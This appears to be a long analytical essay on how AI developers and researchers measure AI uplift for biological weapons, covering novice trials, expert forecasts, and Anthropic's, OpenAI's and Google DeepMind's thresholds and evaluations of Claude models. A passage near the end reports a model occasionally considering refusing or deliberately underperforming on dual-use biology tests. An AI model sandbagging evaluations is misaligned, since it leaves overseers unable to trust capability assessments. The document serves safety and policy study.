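Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest away, at 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance. The virologists' high numbers fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that experts underestimate how hard the work is for others. But the virologists also expected the smallest relative benefit from models, a ratio of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate, so they seem to have misjudged novices'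 ability more than the effect of AI.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an attack or a laboratory accident, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable, since the trial could easily have missed a real effect and tested only some of what an attacker would need.

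The respondents expected little improvement soon. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models give better advice on the DNA task, which is a reason to expect more than 7%.

### From laboratory success to an outbreak

The same survey gives a rough idea of how forecasters connect laboratory results with risk. Their median risk was 0.3% if 5% of people with models completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These answers lie close to a straight line:

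risk ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × *s*,

where *s* is the percentage of people who succeed and the risk is also a percentage. On this reading, about 0.2 points of the risk have nothing to do with novices using AI, and presumably come from accidents and people who are already skilled. That would explain why a fivefold laboratory uplift only about doubles the forecast. It multiplies a part of the risk that was small to begin with.

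*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers only individuals or very small groups trying to start an epidemic. Its model multiplies the number of people by the shares who could make a suitable virus, would not be stopped, and would try in a given year, and then by the chance that an attack spreads. It does this separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with science degrees, and a larger group of others. Righetti later co-authored the Active Site trial.

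In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus of a given complexity and helps people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. If nobody adds safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly able people are not biology PhDs, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to try.

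The ranges are very wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the new capabilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them. Much of their width comes from guesses about intent that are unrelated to AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% without the capabilities and 0.6% with them. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they were estimating parameters for the same model, so their results may share its errors.

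Active Site's trial provides no evidence that models from mid-2025 had reached Righetti's scenario, which requires a gain of 10 percentage points. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval for the core tasks was 6.9 points. The comparison is rough because most participants were undergraduates and had only eight weeks.

### The forecast for VCT

An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), asked experts to estimate risk directly from test scores. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do.

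The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on VCT. Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then had five teams of virologists take the test, and found that o3 already matched the best team in April 2025, at least five years earlier than most participants had expected. VCT's usual baseline covers only virologists working alone, which left open the possibility that teams would still outperform AI. This result weakens that reassurance, although five teams is a small sample.

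Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk is now 1.5%. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, however, respondents put the risk of a slightly broader kind of disaster at a median of 0.3%, even before they saw the laboratory results. These were different people, and some may not have known about o3's score, so the surveys do not prove that anyone changed their mind. But the estimates made after the condition was met show nothing like the fivefold rise that the experts had predicted.

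Another of the experts' answers suggests why. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a particular living virus, slightly less than the 1.5% they gave for a high VCT score. This is odd, because a model that can answer virology questions is much less alarming than one that has been shown to teach half of its users to do the work. The difference may be noise, but respondents may also have assumed that any AI able to beat a team of virologists on VCT would be far more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

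The experts were more confident in safeguards. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if companies prevented misuse of their models and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

### Using cheap tests to predict laboratory uplift

Forecasters had to guess how much a model with a given VCT score would help people in a laboratory. SecureBio's proposed "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict this help, would replace part of that guess with data. SecureBio expects a good correlate to be about ten times cheaper to measure than uplift itself, and a developer could measure it before releasing a model.

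The method needs much more from a trial than the number of people who succeeded:

- a record of what participants asked, what the model answered, what they did next and where they failed
- benchmark tasks that test the skills on which they failed
- results for at least two models of different ability, both in the laboratory and on the benchmark

If one model led participants into a common mistake that a better model would have prevented, the benchmark should show the same difference. The size of the better model's lead on the benchmark should also correspond to any extra uplift it produced.

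Active Site's trial provides the records but not a comparison between models. Participants could switch freely among systems from three companies, so the researchers cannot calculate a separate uplift for each. Scores on Cloning Scenarios, the obvious benchmark for the DNA task, did little to predict the wrong advice models gave there. A good correlate would probably have to use novices' own vague questions instead of questions written by experts.

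The main difficulty is that trials lag behind model releases. Participants got access to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended, and the results came out six months later. By the time researchers know how much a model helps, its successors are in use, so they have to apply the correlate outside the range on which they calibrated it. SecureBio warns that usefulness can jump suddenly even when scores rise smoothly, as happened when coding agents became good enough for everyday work. Extrapolating from two older models would miss such a jump.

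Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that researchers can partly get around this by putting the old participants' questions to newer models. A reader of SecureBio's article had proposed much the same thing, but warned that it requires many assumptions about whether better answers would have changed the outcome. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which METR also published, recommends new trials every six months to keep checking benchmarks against practice. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one a year.

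Each calibration would also apply mainly to the kind of person in the trial. A benchmark that predicts how much a model helps undergraduates may predict little about how much it helps biology graduates, who may fail at different points. And if a developer suppressed its model's scores, as SecureBio fears, the relationship the trials found between scores and help would no longer hold.

Another reader suggested a cheaper kind of trial to run between the large ones. People with and without access to a model would each write a protocol, and a trusted practitioner would carry out the protocols in a laboratory. This would show whether the model's advice works on real biological material, and researchers could repeat it for each generation of models. It would not show whether a novice could follow the protocol by hand, so researchers would still need the full trials.

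## How developers decided that help to novices could not be ruled out

Developers have to choose safeguards before they release a model, and laboratory trials are too slow to inform that choice. In 2025 they had to rely on question sets, red-teaming and trials of written planning. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the model was too weak to help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Neither company said it had found that its model could give such help.

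### Similar thresholds, different burdens of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, sets its lower threshold at a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A model that reaches this threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

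OpenAI's equivalent level is "High", at which a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind has a "critical capability level" for models that significantly help people with limited resources.

"Counterfactual" means compared with what people could do anyway. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic with those of 2023. A fixed date keeps the threshold from drifting upwards. If each model were compared only with the previous one, no single release might ever add enough help to cross the threshold.

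None of the companies defined how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". Anthropic's wording also varies. Its policy refers to people who "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while a footnote in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Read literally, the policy covers only help with the whole path to an attack, while the footnote covers help with any one stage.

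The companies differ more in what they have to prove. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below the threshold or else treat it as though it had crossed. To show this, Anthropic needed a convincing account of the most likely threats, strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and enough elicitation to draw out what a realistic attacker could. It also had to forecast informally how much scores might rise before the next round of tests. In the policy, Anthropic anticipated "a substantial period" in which it could not show that a model was close to the threshold but still could not rule out the risk.

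Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The rule does not itself require OpenAI to act when it is unsure whether a model has reached High, although the company has chosen to do so. Google DeepMind instead sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level, so that it has time to study a model and prepare safeguards.

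Anthropic introduced a new version of its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the old approach as a set of "if-then" commitments, in which a given capability would lead to stricter safeguards. The new version adds published reports that quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). It keeps the novice threshold as CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, a page of unofficial notes, the threshold's wording is almost unchanged, except that it covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

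### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

Anthropic had partly made its decision before it had the test results for Opus 4. It had cleared its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready in time and gain experience running them. Anthropic would therefore use the safeguards on Opus 4 unless the tests showed that it could do without them.

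Most of Anthropic's tests were meant to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also describes rule-in tests, in which a good result shows that a model has crossed one. These are harder to run and usually involve human participants. The table gives results for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time without ASL-3 safeguards.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
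|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of planning and acquisition | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Private questions on biological weapons | Expert level or better on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
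| DNA design task that includes suppliers' screening | Full success for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |
| Red-teaming by biosecurity specialists | No fixed line | Substantially more risk at some stages | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

Opus 4 reached Anthropic's threshold on VCT and on one of the two long tasks. It fell short on the weapons questions, the DNA design task and LAB-Bench, and in the trial it stayed within the range Anthropic considered acceptable. The policy required strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and these mixed results could not provide that, even though a simple count of them would probably have favored clearing the model.

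Some of the reassuring results were also weak evidence. Anthropic considered the weapons questions unreliable because people graded them by hand, and Opus 4 had scored one question lower than two older Claude models. On LAB-Bench, Opus 4 fell short only at interpreting figures, and it had no search or bioinformatics tools, which an attacker could have supplied.

The worrying results were not conclusive either. The scores on the long tasks count only the best of five attempts, and a novice might not know which attempt was right. Anthropic raised this problem with a different test, a set of creative biology questions, where it preferred the average score because an attacker could not check the answers. Still, counting the best attempt is the cautious choice when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability.

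The red-teaming specialists, from the consulting firm Deloitte, questioned the model over three days and found that it still made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding. But Anthropic also reports that some outside testers thought Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

### The planning trial

For the trial, Anthropic recruited groups of 8 to 10 people through two contractors and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a private rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. All participants made critical failures, so even the better plans would presumably not have worked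 as written.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out help to novices. The size of the trial supports that judgement, because it was so small that the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points on the averages for both the control group and the Opus 4 group, but didn't explain what the margin meant. If it was the standard deviation among nine people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If it was a standard error or a confidence interval, the range is wider.

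The same calculation for Sonnet 4, whose margin was 11 points, gives an interval from about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below the limit. This fits Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently, although the company had tested an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.

Sonnet 4's other results were less clear. It scored above 50% on both long tasks, so under Anthropic's rule those results did not rule out help to novices, and it had beaten the expert average on VCT. Anthropic cleared it anyway, partly because specialists found it clearly weaker than Opus 4 and about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had to use its judgement for both models, because no formula would have produced both decisions from these scores.

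### A threshold of 125%

Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic's upper line, five times the control group's score, comes to 125%. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release, quotes a reply in which someone, apparently from Anthropic, acknowledges that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". This suggests that the scale has a maximum, presumably 100%, in which case no group could have scored more than four times the control group's average.

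Anthropic gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which does not solve the problem on either of the meanings that Ho and Berg considered. With a control score *c* of 0.25, the assisted group's score *t* would have to be:

- 105%, if raw uplift means *t* − *c*
- 125%, if it means (*t* − *c*)/*t*

One workable definition is (*t* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), the share of the possible improvement that the assisted group achieved. A raw uplift of 0.8 would then require a score of 85%, and Opus 4's raw uplift would be about 0.51. But Anthropic has not said that it meant this definition.

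The upper line was impossible to reach, but this made no difference in May 2025 because Anthropic was trying to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The limit for that was 2.8, which corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's average. The upper line would be a problem if Anthropic wanted to use the trial to show that a model had crossed the threshold, because the control group did so well that even perfect plans would fall short of the line.

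The ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, 63% would have been 2.86 times as high, and Opus 4 would have been over the limit. With so few people, chance could easily produce a three-point difference.

It is also unclear how Anthropic arrived at 2.8 and 5. The company attributes both numbers to its own threat analysis. It says it applied a similar standard to written plans to be conservative, although such plans are a much weaker proxy for a real attempt. Without seeing the analysis, outsiders cannot tell whether 2.8 is strict or lenient.

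### OpenAI's precautionary decision

OpenAI had warned in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* predicts that upcoming models will reach the High capability level, and notes that getting access to laboratories and materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

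In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software to carry out tasks, and treated it as High. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. Both times it called the decision precautionary, since it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, OpenAI's models had generally done better than the median expert but struggled to match the experts' consensus answers.

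Public benchmark scores cannot explain when OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on VCT, yet OpenAI judged it below its High capability threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded the expert average on VCT, but Anthropic kept its older safeguards for that model. At both companies, a high VCT score removed one argument that a model was safe but was not enough on its own to bring stronger safeguards.

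### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's published evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions. In August 2025, the company reported that a later model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold. In November, it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level, explaining that the model's answers were accurate and occasionally actionable but generally not complete or detailed enough to significantly help people with low or medium resources. The company therefore seems to have relied less on public benchmarks than on an assessment of what the model could explain.

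Six months earlier, Anthropic had been unable to make such a claim about Opus 4. Google may have had better evidence about its model, or it may have required less evidence before clearing it. The two companies have not published enough for outsiders to tell which.

Most of the published evidence about what xAI's models can do in biology comes from public benchmarks, but xAI has not used them to trigger safeguards. In August 2025, it adopted a release criterion that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This criterion tests the safeguards, which suits a company that already assumes its models could be dangerous, but it doesn't measure how much harm someone could do if the safeguards failed.

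Meta relied on public benchmarks the most. They made up much of its published case that it could safely release the weights of its coding model, CWM. A Meta trial of attack planning with an older model, Llama 3, had found no significant uplift for people with little or no training. Benchmarks are better suited to clearing a model, as Meta aimed to do with CWM, because failing a test of necessary skills is stronger evidence of inability than passing is of ability.

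### What developers could safely publish

In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. OpenAI and Meta had run trials on older models, so the list reflects practice in 2025 better than it reflects the companies' full record. Ho and Berg also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not set clear risk thresholds for individual tests. They could point out the 125% problem only because Anthropic had published its threshold and its control score. A company that publishes neither avoids such criticism, which discourages openness.

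Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic does not describe the threats it considers most serious, because doing so might encourage people to attempt them. It also withholds some thresholds and results, but it shares its full assessment with its outside testers, so a few people who can judge the information do see it.

This does not justify omitting the maximum score or the meaning of an error margin, neither of which would help an attacker. Other companies have made similar omissions. OpenAI reported that o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 81% on a public biology benchmark, but did not report that human experts with internet access had scored about 79%. That baseline was already public, and omitting it made the result look less notable than it was.

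Ho and Berg ask whom the evaluations are meant to inform, since the public, policymakers and developers may need different details. A developer could keep its questions and rubric private and still publish the number of participants, the scale, the margins of error and the result that would have changed its decision. Outsiders could then check the reasoning, though they would still have to trust that the private test measured the right skills.

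### Whether developers have reason to test too little

Ho and Berg pointed to developers' incentive not to find dangerous capabilities, and they also saw some signs of uneven effort. OpenAI's section on biological risk for o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than those for its previous releases, while Anthropic's grew from several paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4 about 15 months later.

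In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted safeguards that they had not shown to be necessary, which is some evidence against the suspicion that developers hide findings that their models may be dangerous. But Anthropic had prepared its safeguards in advance and could release Opus 4 with them straight away. A company that had no safeguards ready and faced a long delay would have a much stronger incentive to find its model harmless.

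About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting the model's weights from certain employees with access to them. Anthropic called the revision minor. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* expresses doubt that the change was justified and objects that a commitment means less if a company can loosen it just before it applies. It also credits Anthropic for recording the change publicly, since critics might otherwise never have noticed it.

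Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was below the threshold. Outside review would reduce this conflict of interest, and the policy has since moved toward it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review since April 2026.

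### What caution costs

The argument for adding safeguards without proof that they are needed is that a developer can later relax unnecessary safeguards but cannot undo an attack. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* goes further, arguing that a company that never has to scale back excessive security is probably using too little. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company may remove or adjust the safeguards if it concludes that Opus 4 is below the threshold.

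The safeguards, which include classifiers that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of biological content, do have drawbacks for legitimate users. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* puts the extra computing cost at about 1%, though a reader replied that 4% was more likely and 10% plausible. Neither estimate covers protecting the model's weights. The commentary's call for examples of harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked drew only a few, one of them from someone reading scientific documents.

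Even a very accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 out of a million biology requests are dangerous, and a filter catches nine of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. It would block about 5,000 harmless requests to stop nine dangerous ones. Most of those 5,000 would probably come from people researching topics close to the dangerous ones, including vaccines and treatments.

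Anthropic offers exemptions from some of the blocking to organisations it has vetted. To qualify, they need an established relationship with the company, basic security and a record of following its rules. A large research institute can meet these conditions more easily than a student or a new laboratory. Users could also switch to a model with weaker safeguards, such as Sonnet 4 or OpenAI's o3. That made the safeguards less of a burden but limited the protection they gave, since an attacker could switch too.

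Ho and Berg thought the evidence of danger was weak but that Anthropic was largely justified in acting. These positions are compatible because the evidence was weak mainly in that the tests could not settle whether the model was dangerous, and they did not show that it was harmless. The verdict depends on the safeguards having only modest drawbacks, and it would be harder to defend if they had blocked much of ordinary biology.

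Anthropic has since moved beyond "cannot rule out" for its strongest models. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*.

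## How developers judge help to experts and novel weapons

A developer that assumes its model could help a novice make a known weapon still has to judge how much the model could help experts make a new one. Anthropic faced this question in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, which it offers only to vetted organisations, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. These two findings are compatible only because of how Anthropic defines that threshold.

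Misuse by trained people is already a practical concern for Anthropic. In September 2026, the company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This does not establish that anyone was building a weapon or that Claude gave them anything they lacked.

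### The higher thresholds

OpenAI calls the higher level in its 2025 Preparedness Framework "Critical". A model reaches it in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind had no second biology level when Ho and Berg compared the companies in 2025.

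Anthropic has changed its higher threshold more than once. In 2025 it was called CBRN-4, and part of its definition, quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), was lifting a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. The post notes that a model could help a state a great deal without reaching this threshold. Anthropic decided in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed it. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator thezvi calls this a non-trivial decision and notes that Anthropic was already giving priority to preparing stricter safeguards.

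CB-2, the threshold that replaced CBRN-4, at first focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under version 3.3 of the policy, which Anthropic explained in its May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, a model must "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons to meet the threshold. With such a model's help, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

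Anthropic called this a clarification. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a critical commentary, calls it a weakening, because the new test is strictly harder to meet and no other kind of help counts. It also objects to the assumption that leading specialists are the only bottleneck.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten teams could attempt a novel weapon in a given year, each with a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is then 0.1. A model that doubled every team's chance would raise this to 0.2. So would a model that let ten more teams try, each also with a 1% chance, because they no longer needed a specialist. Under the new wording, only the second model would cross CB-2, even though both add the same risk.

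Testers can check substitution more directly than "significant" help, which is one advantage of the new wording. They can give a model to people without the specialist knowledge and see whether those people perform as well as the specialists.

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card 12 days after the Opus 4.8 card. In it, the company judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a novel bioweapon and "materially increase their chances of success". It would be hard to place such a model below a threshold for significant help to expert-backed teams.

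### Why question sets cannot decide

Benchmarks can't directly test whether a model could help create a novel weapon, because they need an answer key and nobody has one for a weapon that does not exist. Questions about known biology can test for some of the background knowledge, but every leading model now has it.

The scores also do not track the capability Anthropic was trying to judge. Across its chemical and biological tests as a whole, Anthropic found "significant capability gains" in Mythos 5 over Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest earlier model. On VCT, however, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Mythos Preview 57%. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 77%, below Mythos Preview (81%) and the less capable Opus 4.7 (82%). Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5 giving shorter answers and skipping small steps that earn marks under the rubric. It therefore uses these tests only for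 the novice threshold, CB-1, and only as one indicator among several.

### Planning trials with PhD-level participants

To measure how much a model helps experts, Anthropic has turned to exercises in which trained people use it for hours or days. Two of these exercises had control groups with only the internet. In a virology task for Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those without it. In a later trial of Mythos Preview with 33 participants, the group with the model averaged 0.64 and the control group averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Graders did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

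The second ratio is only 1.73, although Mythos Preview is the stronger model. The lower ratio is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. The control group already scored 0.37, so the ratio could be at most 2.7, and the assisted group achieved about 43% of the possible improvement.

The exercises for Mythos 5 were smaller, and the biological ones had no reported internet-only group.

| Exercise with Mythos 5 | Participants | Comparison | Result |
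|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three: a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models | None reported | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps; every plan had critical gaps |
| Novel chemical agent | Ten PhD chemists | Seven with the model, three with only the internet | Mostly moderate uplift |
| Defence against a crop disease | Six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

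In the biological scenario, teams reported the least help with acquisition and production, two of the barriers that sceptics emphasise. But "uplift" here means the teams' own impression of how much the model helped. Novices in Active Site's trial changed their minds about the models over eight weeks, so impressions from a short exercise are weak evidence.

The chemistry trial did have a control group, but it had only three chemists, compared with seven who used the model. If each chemist with the model is paired with each one without, there are 21 pairs. The chemist with the model would have to score higher in at least 20 of them for a standard rank test to give a two-sided *p*-value below 0.05. Participants felt that the model had substituted for expertise they lacked, which is close to the wording of CB-2. Anthropic says, however, that problems of physics and scale would still have held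 their plans back.

### Specialists against generalists

Anthropic regards the crop-disease exercise as its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. The participants had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. The task was defensive, but it required the same kind of end-to-end scientific design as a novel weapon.

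Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic reads this as a sign that access to Mythos 5 "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". Expert graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

With six teams, chance could easily have produced that ranking. If specialists and generalists were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places on a given measure one time in five. Every team used the model, so the exercise cannot show that the specialists would have won without it. The specialists might have known no more than the generalists about the particular problem, or their language-model partners might have been less skilled.

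The result still deserves attention because substitution would produce a result like this. A larger exercise that included unassisted teams of specialists and generalists could test the claim properly. The share of the specialists' advantage that the model supplies is (*G′* − *G*)/(*S* − *G*), where *S* and *G* are the average scores of specialists and generalists without a model, and *G′* is the generalists' score with one. A value of 1 or more would mean full substitution on that task. Anthropic's exercise measured *G′* but neither *S* nor *G*.

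### What the red-teamers found

Specialists from Anthropic, Deloitte and elsewhere also questioned the model across the stages of weapons development. They described it as a force multiplier that made expert research faster and broader, and two biology experts rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist. Several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant.

They also found faults that could ruin a real project. The model tended to propose elaborate designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It was overconfident, and reviewers repeatedly had to make it revise or withdraw its first plans. It underestimated how small failures accumulate in a laboratory, and it made occasional basic errors that would have been disastrous if nobody had checked. The external red team noticed that it often identified a scientific flaw in a request and carried out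 the request anyway.

An expert could catch many of these mistakes, so red-teaming can support both of Anthropic's conclusions. A model with these faults may be very useful to people who know the field, but much less useful to people who rely on it for judgement they lack.

### Tests of sequence design

Two automated tests, developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, require a model to work with unpublished biological data, so it cannot have seen the answers in training. Both use harmless material. Anthropic calls the skills these tests measure necessary but insufficient for designing novel sequences that could cause harm.

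In the first test, the model receives RNA sequences with a score for each, but no explanation of what the score measures. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. The prediction part uses the Spearman correlation, which compares the model's ranking of the sequences with the true one. If there are *n* sequences without ties and *d* is the difference between a sequence's two ranks, the correlation is

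ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages about 0 for guessing.

Anthropic set two thresholds for notable capability: an average score above the 75th percentile of human participants, and an average score above the best participant's. Mythos 5 passed the first threshold on both prediction and design. It also passed the 90th percentile on prediction, and one of its eight design attempts scored higher than the best participant.

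The second test concerns the protein shell of a virus that gene therapists use because it does not cause disease. The model estimates how likely each of 1,000 altered shells is to assemble correctly. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing gives 0.5. Mythos 5 had the highest median under all five sets of conditions. It also handled training data that could mislead it better than earlier models, which did worse with those data than without them. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that Mythos 5 has better scientific judgement.

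These tests were meant to solve the problem of saturation, but they are already starting to saturate too. On the second test, Anthropic compares models with the score of a simple application of an existing protein model, and every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has beaten that score. Anthropic added two measures to the RNA task because the original ones did not separate its most recent models well.

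They may also understate what models can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later card, notes that people had two to three hours for the RNA task, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (the units of text it processes), worth about $50. The review estimates that people received 2 to 10 times the model's resources, but its own wage figures of $150 to $250 an hour imply 6 to 15 times, excluding the cost of the model's computing hardware. In another version of the task, Anthropic doubled the token budget and gave models eight earlier attempts with their scores. Mythos 5 improved on most measures, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the larger budget and how much from the examples.

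### The case for "not crossed"

Anthropic gives two main reasons for its verdict on Mythos 5. The model was weak at open-ended ideas, reliably recombining published knowledge but rarely proposing anything that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, as the red-teamers' complaints illustrate. Both weaknesses suggest that it could not substitute for a world-leading specialist, who contributes much of their value through original ideas and a sense of what will fail.

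Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Anthropic notes that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific knowledge, skill with language models and repeated attempts. This is a better reason to doubt novices than the well-resourced team that CB-2 concerns, which could hire people with those skills. Anthropic also expects that better tools and prompts could fix some of the model's faults, such as inventing citations and forgetting instructions.

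It also lists as a limitation that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. The test results could therefore overstate or understate the model's capability, since the designs might be worse than they looked on paper, or graders might have wrongly rejected some that would have worked.

Anthropic also found that a version of the model without safeguards sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dual-use and harmful biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this was too rare to affect its conclusions. But the verdict depends on what the model could not do, so even occasional underperformance weakens the evidence.

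Anthropic admits that Mythos 5 is near the CB-2 threshold and that the verdict is "much less clear" than for earlier models. In 2025, the company required proof that a model was safely below the novice threshold. Mythos 5 would probably have failed the same requirement for CB-2, because Anthropic thinks it may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

Despite the verdict, Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that send advanced biology requests to a less capable model, and reserved the full abilities of Mythos 5 for vetted users. But it wrote that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting the model without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. It judged the overall risk from novel weapons to be low but significantly uncertain, and higher than for any previous model.

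### Later models and looser filters

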